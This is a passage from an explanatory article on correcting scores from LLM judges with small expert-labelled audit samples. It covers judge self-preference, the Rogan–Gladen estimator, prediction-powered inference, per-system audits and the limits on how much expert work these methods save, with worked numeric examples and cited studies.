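Combining five judge models, with weights learned from human ratings, reduced average self-preference to 0.15. The combination agreed with human ratings about as well as GPT-4o alone.

These judges were all prompted, and none of the studies changed only the image encoder or the base model, so the likely effects on a fine-tuned captioning model are inferred. If the labeller and a system use the same encoder, and that encoder loses small details, both may miss a hairline fracture. The labeller would then accept the system's wrong answer. It might also reject a correct answer from a system with a better encoder, because it doesn't detect the fracture that the answer mentions. A shared base language model is more likely to cause the same factual errors in both and a preference for familiar wording.

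The effect on scores depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time, and the labeller accepts 90% of their correct answers, 25% of the unrelated system's wrong answers and 35% of the related one's. The unrelated system's silver score is then 64% and the related one's is 68%. If both systems were right 90% of the time, the same acceptance rates would put the related system ahead by only one point.

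Fine-tuning a labeller on expert verdicts may reduce its favouritism, which would fit the results of the left-out-family test on TruthfulQA. But training on more verdicts probably can't help it detect details that its encoder has lost, unless the encoder is retrained too.

An evaluator could test for this by fine-tuning two labellers on the same expert verdicts, one with the encoder of the system being scored and one with a different encoder. Experts would judge a sample of answers from that system and an unrelated one. If the first labeller accepts 35% of the related system's wrong answers and 25% of the unrelated one's, while the second accepts 25% of both, the shared encoder is a likely cause of the gap. If both labellers accept more of the related system's wrong answers, its mistakes may be harder to spot.

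## Correcting silver scores with a small expert sample

An evaluator who suspects that a labeller favours some systems can use the differences between gold and silver labels in an audit sample to correct the scores. How well this works depends on how many answers the experts label, which ones they label, and how much they agree.

### Two audits

*Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (November 2026) tested whether invented case notes could train a classifier that works on real ones. The classifier reads a social worker's note and picks the client's most pressing need from 18 categories. A prompted model, Qwen3-32B, produced silver labels for 6,254 real test notes, and one author then labelled 250 of them without seeing the model's labels.

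The model's labels matched the author's on 68.8% of the notes (kappa = 0.646). Agreement was 94% on transportation and 85% on housing, but the author confirmed the model's label on only two of the ten notes in the catch-all category "other". Their labels also differed on notes that mentioned several needs.

| Classifier trained on | Macro-F1, silver labels (6,254 notes) | Macro-F1, gold labels (250 notes) |
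|---|---|---|
| Real notes | 0.528 | 0.598 |
| Invented notes, full method | 0.438 | 0.502 |
| Invented notes, simple prompt | 0.267 | 0.388 |

The order of the three classifiers stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. With silver labels, the simple-prompt classifier reached 51% of the score of the one trained on real notes. With gold labels it reached 65%, while the full method barely changed, going from 83% to 84%. Circularity could explain this, because Qwen's labels shaped the training data for the first two classifiers but not for the third, so silver labels may have favoured the first two. Chance may also have contributed, because the gold scores rest on far fewer notes. The author relabelled 25 repeated notes identically, but this only shows consistency, so a second coder would have helped.

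The other audit went further and used expert labels to correct a score. Redpine Science is a service that lets AI models search more than 20 million scientific articles. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026) measured how much the service improved a model's answers to 179 biomedical questions. Both authors work for Redpine, so they have an interest in the result. A language model wrote every question from an article in Redpine's own collection, which may favour the product whoever labels the answers.

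Claude Opus 5 answered each question twice, once with web search alone and once with both web search and Redpine Science. Each answer key listed two to four claims that a good answer should make. Claude Sonnet 5, a prompted judge, found 70.2% of these claims in the answers from web search alone and 80.1% in the answers that also used Redpine Science. The gain, calculated from unrounded scores, was 10.0 points, with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 14.2.

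Three experts then labelled the answers to 40 of the questions without knowing which set-up had produced them. Correcting the judge's figure with their labels raised the estimated gain to 15.5 points, but the interval now ran from −1.9 to 33.0, so the corrected result is compatible with no gain. Dorm and Vesterbacka attribute the wide interval to their choice of questions for the experts. The judge had rated the two answers equal on 88 of the 179 questions, and the experts labelled only two of those 88, so two questions had to represent almost half of the test.

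The experts also disagreed with one another a lot. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.53 on whether an answer made a claim and 0.49 when the experts also had to separate contradicted claims from missing ones. Dorm and Vesterbacka had set minimums of 0.80 and 0.667 in advance, so they drew no conclusion about whether the judge was good enough. Sonnet 5 agreed with individual experts slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (an average kappa of 0.59 compared with 0.48). A correction treats the expert labels as the truth, so with this much disagreement, three other experts might have produced a different corrected score.

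### Correcting from error rates

One way to correct a silver score is to work backwards from the labeller's sensitivity and specificity. The labeller accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones, so

silver rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (silver rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) both apply it to language models used as judges.

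In the first section's audit sample, the labeller had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, and it accepted 64% of the answers. The formula gives (0.64 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.39 / 0.65 = 0.60, which is the gold score.

The denominator measures how informative the labels are. At 0.65, a one-point error in the silver rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the corrected rate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the denominator would be 0.20 and the same error would grow to five points. If the labeller guessed at random, the denominator would be zero and no correction would be possible.

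*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, uses this method to estimate what share of 65,704 pairs taken from different reviewers were similar. A model judged whether each pair was similar. On a labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (sensitivity 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (specificity 0.968). At this specificity, the model would label 3.2% of pairs similar even if none were. When the silver rate fell below that level, the formula gave a negative number and the team set the result to zero.

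Rare events are hard to estimate this way. If the model labels 4% of pairs similar, the corrected rate is 1.0% with three mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs and 2.2% with two, so changing one label would more than double the estimate. An evaluator counting rare but dangerous errors in X-ray reports would face the same problem. To account for this uncertainty, the team redrew the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times and took its interval from the spread of the results. The interval still depends on the error rates being the same for all 65,704 pairs.

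### Correcting from the average difference

Prediction-powered inference, the method behind the corrected Redpine figure, doesn't need the error rates. The evaluator takes the silver score and adds the average difference between the gold and silver labels in the audit sample:

corrected score = mean silver label on the other answers + mean of (gold − silver) in the audit sample

Suppose the 200 audited answers all come from one system, and the labeller accepts 64% of 10,000 further answers from it. On the 200 audited answers, the experts accepted 60% and the labeller 64%, so the average difference (expert minus labeller) is −0.04. The corrected score is 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.60.

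The margin of error has two parts, one from the further answers and one from the audit sample. The gold and silver labels differ on 32 of the 200 answers, or 0.16, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives a variance of 0.1584. The 95% margin is then

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 10,000 + 0.1584 / 200) ≈ 0.056

The 200 gold labels alone would give a margin of 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200), or about 0.068. To reach 0.056 without silver labels, the experts would have to label about 294 answers.

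| Method | Estimate | 95% margin | Gold labels needed for the same margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver labels, uncorrected | 0.64 | 0.009 | – |
| 200 gold labels alone | 0.60 | 0.068 | 200 |
| Correction from error rates | 0.60 | 0.078 | 152 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.60 | 0.056 | 294 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weighting | 0.60 | 0.051 | 352 |

The uncorrected score is wrong, even though it has by far the smallest margin of error. That margin accounts only for chance in which answers the labeller saw, not for the labeller's mistakes.

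Correcting from error rates does worse here than ignoring the silver labels. It uses the gold labels only to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and ignores the fact that experts accepted 60% of a random sample. The last row of the table is a weighted average of the prediction-powered estimate and the plain gold score, with a weight of about 0.66 on the prediction-powered estimate. The best weight depends on how closely the silver labels track the gold ones. If the silver labels were useless, the best weight would be zero and the average would equal the gold score.

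More silver labels would hardly help, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 audited answers. Even unlimited silver labels would only reduce the simple version's margin from 0.056 to 0.055.

The answers used to fine-tune the labeller can't go into the average difference. But if they come from a random sample of the same system's answers, the evaluator can still average in their gold labels like any others.

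The error-rate formula has an advantage when the audit sample contains a different mix of correct and wrong answers from the main set. If a second system is right 90% of the time and the labeller's error rates are the same for it, its silver score is 83.5%. The error-rate formula corrects this to 90%, while subtracting the first system's four-point difference would give 79.5%.

Prediction-powered inference needs an audit sample that represents all the answers, or weights that correct for an unrepresentative one. On the 22 Redpine questions that all three experts labelled, the gain was 24.9 points according to the experts and 29.9 according to the judge. Without weights, the formula would give a gain of 10.0 + (24.9 − 29.9) = 5.0 points, not 15.5. A uniform random sample of 22 questions should have included about 11 on which the judge's scores showed no difference, and this one included at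 most two. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore had to weight the questions, and the weights account for much of the difference between 5.0 and 15.5.

### Why each system needs its own audit

Both corrections fail if the evaluator measures the labeller's error rates on one system and applies them to another. Suppose two systems are each right 60% of the time, and the labeller has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. The labeller rejects 75% of the wrong answers from a system unrelated to it, but only 55% of those from a sibling in the same model family, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the sibling.

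| | Unrelated system | Sibling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold score | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Silver score | 64% | 72% | 8 points |
| Corrected with the unrelated system's error rates | 60% | 72% | 12 points |
| Corrected with error rates from a pooled audit | 53% | 67% | 15 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

Correcting the sibling's score with the unrelated system's error rates leaves it at about 72%, so the correction removes none of the favouritism. It also makes the comparison worse by widening the eight-point gap between the silver scores to 12 points, because the formula divides the gap by 0.65. Pooling equal numbers of answers from both systems into one audit does not solve this, because the pooled specificity of 0.65 is wrong for each system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses this problem and finds that the bias can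 become severe when the labeller is only slightly better than chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a different estimator that can let the judge's error rates vary between parts of the data, but the evaluator still has to know which parts differ.

The labeller's overall accuracy doesn't determine whether silver scores rank systems correctly. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove that silver labels can completely reverse a ranking of systems on yes/no questions if every system answers correctly whenever the labeller does. Such systems differ only on questions the labeller gets wrong, where correct answers are marked wrong, so the best system comes last. In a more realistic test, they used Llama 3 70B's answers as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama was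 right on 79% of the questions, yet its key badly scrambled the ranking. A simulated labeller that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact.

Auditing each system separately costs more. In the first section's example, ten systems gave 1,000 answers each. Auditing 200 answers per system would take 2,000 gold labels, or $8,000 at *ProMedical*'s rate of $4 per label, compared with $40,000 for labelling all 10,000 answers. With the first section's error rates and the best weighting, each score would have a margin of about 5.5 points, so systems a few points apart would still be hard to distinguish.

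If the experts judge every system on the same questions, the evaluator can estimate the difference between two systems directly, and questions that are hard for both add less noise. Dorner and colleagues derive the best weighting for such a comparison, but it can change from pair to pair, which gives each system several slightly different scores. The results might then rank system A above B, B above C and C above A.

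### Why silver labels may only halve the expert work

In the example, silver labels made 200 gold labels as useful as up to 352. Dorner and colleagues show that this gain has a limit, which is low for the strongest systems. If the labeller agrees with the gold labels no more often than the system answers correctly, silver labels can at most double the effective number of gold labels. In that case, an evaluator who needs 1,000 gold labels without a labeller would still need at least 500 with one.

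The result rests on several assumptions:

- Gold and silver labels are both yes/no.
- The experts label a random sample of the answers.
- The correction is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average.
- The correction uses only the labels, not the content of the questions.
- The labeller agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right.

The greatest possible gain from any correction of this kind is 1 / (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the gold and silver labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that r² can't exceed one half under the last assumption, so the gain can't exceed 2.

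An example shows where the one half comes from. Suppose a system gets 90 of 100 answers right and the labeller makes ten mistakes. The labels are most informative if the labeller rejects all ten wrong answers and its mistakes are all rejections of correct ones. It then accepts 80 correct answers and rejects ten correct and ten wrong ones, so a rejected answer is equally likely to be correct or wrong.

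Without silver labels, the variance of the gold label is 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09. With them, only the rejected fifth of the answers is still uncertain, and the variance falls to 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.05. Each gold label is then worth 0.09 / 0.05 = 1.8 gold labels used without silver labels. If the system is right 99% of the time and the labeller makes one mistake in 100, the value is 1.98. It approaches 2 as the system improves but never reaches it.

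Real gains were usually smaller. On MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 replaced the experts on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, some gains approached two, but none reached it. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model judged the weakest. Dorner and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of the method, which rarely found gains above 50%.

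Splitting the questions by subject might get around the limit, because a labeller that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects. This rarely worked on MMLU. The gain exceeded two in six of 57 subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, and in one when Llama 3.1 405B judged GPT-4. Using the labeller's confidence instead of a yes or no consistently increased the gain, but the gain stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

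The limit is higher when the labeller judges more accurately than the system answers. If the labeller makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from two to four. Dorner and colleagues expect labellers to be more accurate than the system where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. A fine-tuned labeller may be more accurate than some systems but not others. GPT-judge, for example, was right far more often than the GPT-3 systems it scored. For a system that is right 58% of the time, a labeller with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 could make each gold label worth up to 2.7. But GPT-judge was right less often than the person whose answers it scored, so the limit of two applies to those answers. A labeller therefore saves less expert work as systems improve, unless it improves too.

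### Choosing which answers the experts see

With only a few dozen gold labels, a random sample can be unrepresentative by bad luck. *Metric Match* reduces this risk when the aim is to find out how well a labeller's scores track human ones. It uses other models as stand-ins for the experts:

1. The labeller and several other models score every answer.
2. The evaluator measures how well the labeller's scores match the other models' scores across the whole set.
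3. The evaluator draws 20 random samples of the size the experts can handle and measures the same match within each.
4. The experts label the sample whose match is closest to the figure for the whole set.

The team tested this with five models on 15 sets of human ratings, using samples of 5 to 50 answers. Compared with random sampling, the method reduced the error in the estimated reliability by 18.7% on average, and experts needed to label 32.5% fewer answers for the same accuracy. On a set of medical texts, it needed 25 expert labels instead of 50. At $500 an hour and five minutes per label, that would save $1,041.67.

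The advantage appears mainly on average. *Metric Match* had a lower average error than random sampling in 83.8% of comparisons, but it beat a random sample in only 53.8% of single trials. With 50 labels, it was about as likely to do worse as better. It also did worse on some datasets, apparently because samples that represented how well the models agreed with each other did not represent how well they agreed with people. If the models share the labeller's mistakes, comparing them can't reveal which answers are affected.

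*Metric Match* estimates a labeller's reliability, not a system's score. Evaluators who want to correct scores should be careful about reusing its sample, because the margins calculated above assume that the experts saw a random sample.

*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) addresses a different task, checking whether a new version of a model is worse than the old one. If both versions give the same answer to a question, the difference in their scores is exactly zero and no expert needs to review it. If they agree on 90% of questions, the experts can concentrate on the other 10%.

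The evaluator can also use a judge model to direct the experts toward the disagreements that look most suspicious. For the result to stay valid, the evaluator must decide whether to request each label before seeing it, and every disagreement must have some minimum chance of selection. Even a poor judge model then won't bias the result, though it may waste the experts' time.

The Redpine audit also concentrated on questions where the two answers seemed to differ, but the judge decided what counted as a difference. Two different answers with the same silver score may have different gold scores, so the experts still had to check some of these pairs. Captions raise the same difficulty, because two systems seldom describe an image in identical words.

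### Reusing expert labels from earlier rounds

Developers who evaluate one model after another accumulate gold labels. *HERO* (Ruan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses these labels to correct the scores in a new round that has no gold labels. Three of the seven authors list Roblox, a games company, as an affiliation, and the data came from a technology company that evaluates generators of 3D objects. Most silver labels in the case studies came from less specialised human annotators, but the method also allows silver labels from models.

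The method first estimates each annotator's sensitivity and specificity from past rounds. It compares the annotators' labels with gold labels where those exist, and uses the other answers to estimate how the annotators' labels relate to one another. It then looks for the overall score that best explains the new silver labels, given those estimates. With a single annotator, this amounts to the error-rate formula with sensitivity and specificity taken from past rounds.

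The second step reduces noise by using features that both rounds share, such as the prompts. If the new round happens to contain more prompts of a kind that usually produces defects, the method adjusts for the difference.

In one case study, annotators looked for defects in generated objects, and experts had labelled about 10% of the past examples. The true defect rate, derived from the published errors, was 24%.

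| Method | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the annotators | 11.0% | 13.1 points |
| Error rates from past gold labels only | 6.9% | 20.9 points |
| HERO, first step | 30.2% | 9.3 points |
| HERO, both steps | 28.8% | 8.0 points |

(The typical error is the root mean squared error over repeated samples.)

HERO was clearly better than a majority vote, which missed more than half of the defects. But an error of eight points is still large, because differences of a few points can decide which model a company releases, as Ruan and colleagues point out.

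The method assumes that a labeller's error rates carry over from the old round to the new one. Ruan and colleagues consider this a mild requirement but accept that it may not always hold. It often won't hold for a model that scores other models. Both GenEval and the fine-tuned judges that Singh and colleagues tested became less accurate on the output of newer systems. If specificity has fallen from 0.75 to 0.55 since the last round, a system that is right 60% of the time will score about 72% under the old error rates, as the sibling did. HERO also assumes that labellers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for models that share training data.

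A few new gold labels can show whether the old error rates still hold. If the specificity is still 0.75, the labeller should accept about 12 or 13 of every 50 wrong answers. If it accepts 22, the specificity has probably fallen. Finding 50 wrong answers takes about 125 gold labels when a system is right 60% of the time, but about 500 when it is right 90% of the time. For strong systems, this check may therefore take more gold labels than a fresh audit of 200 answers.
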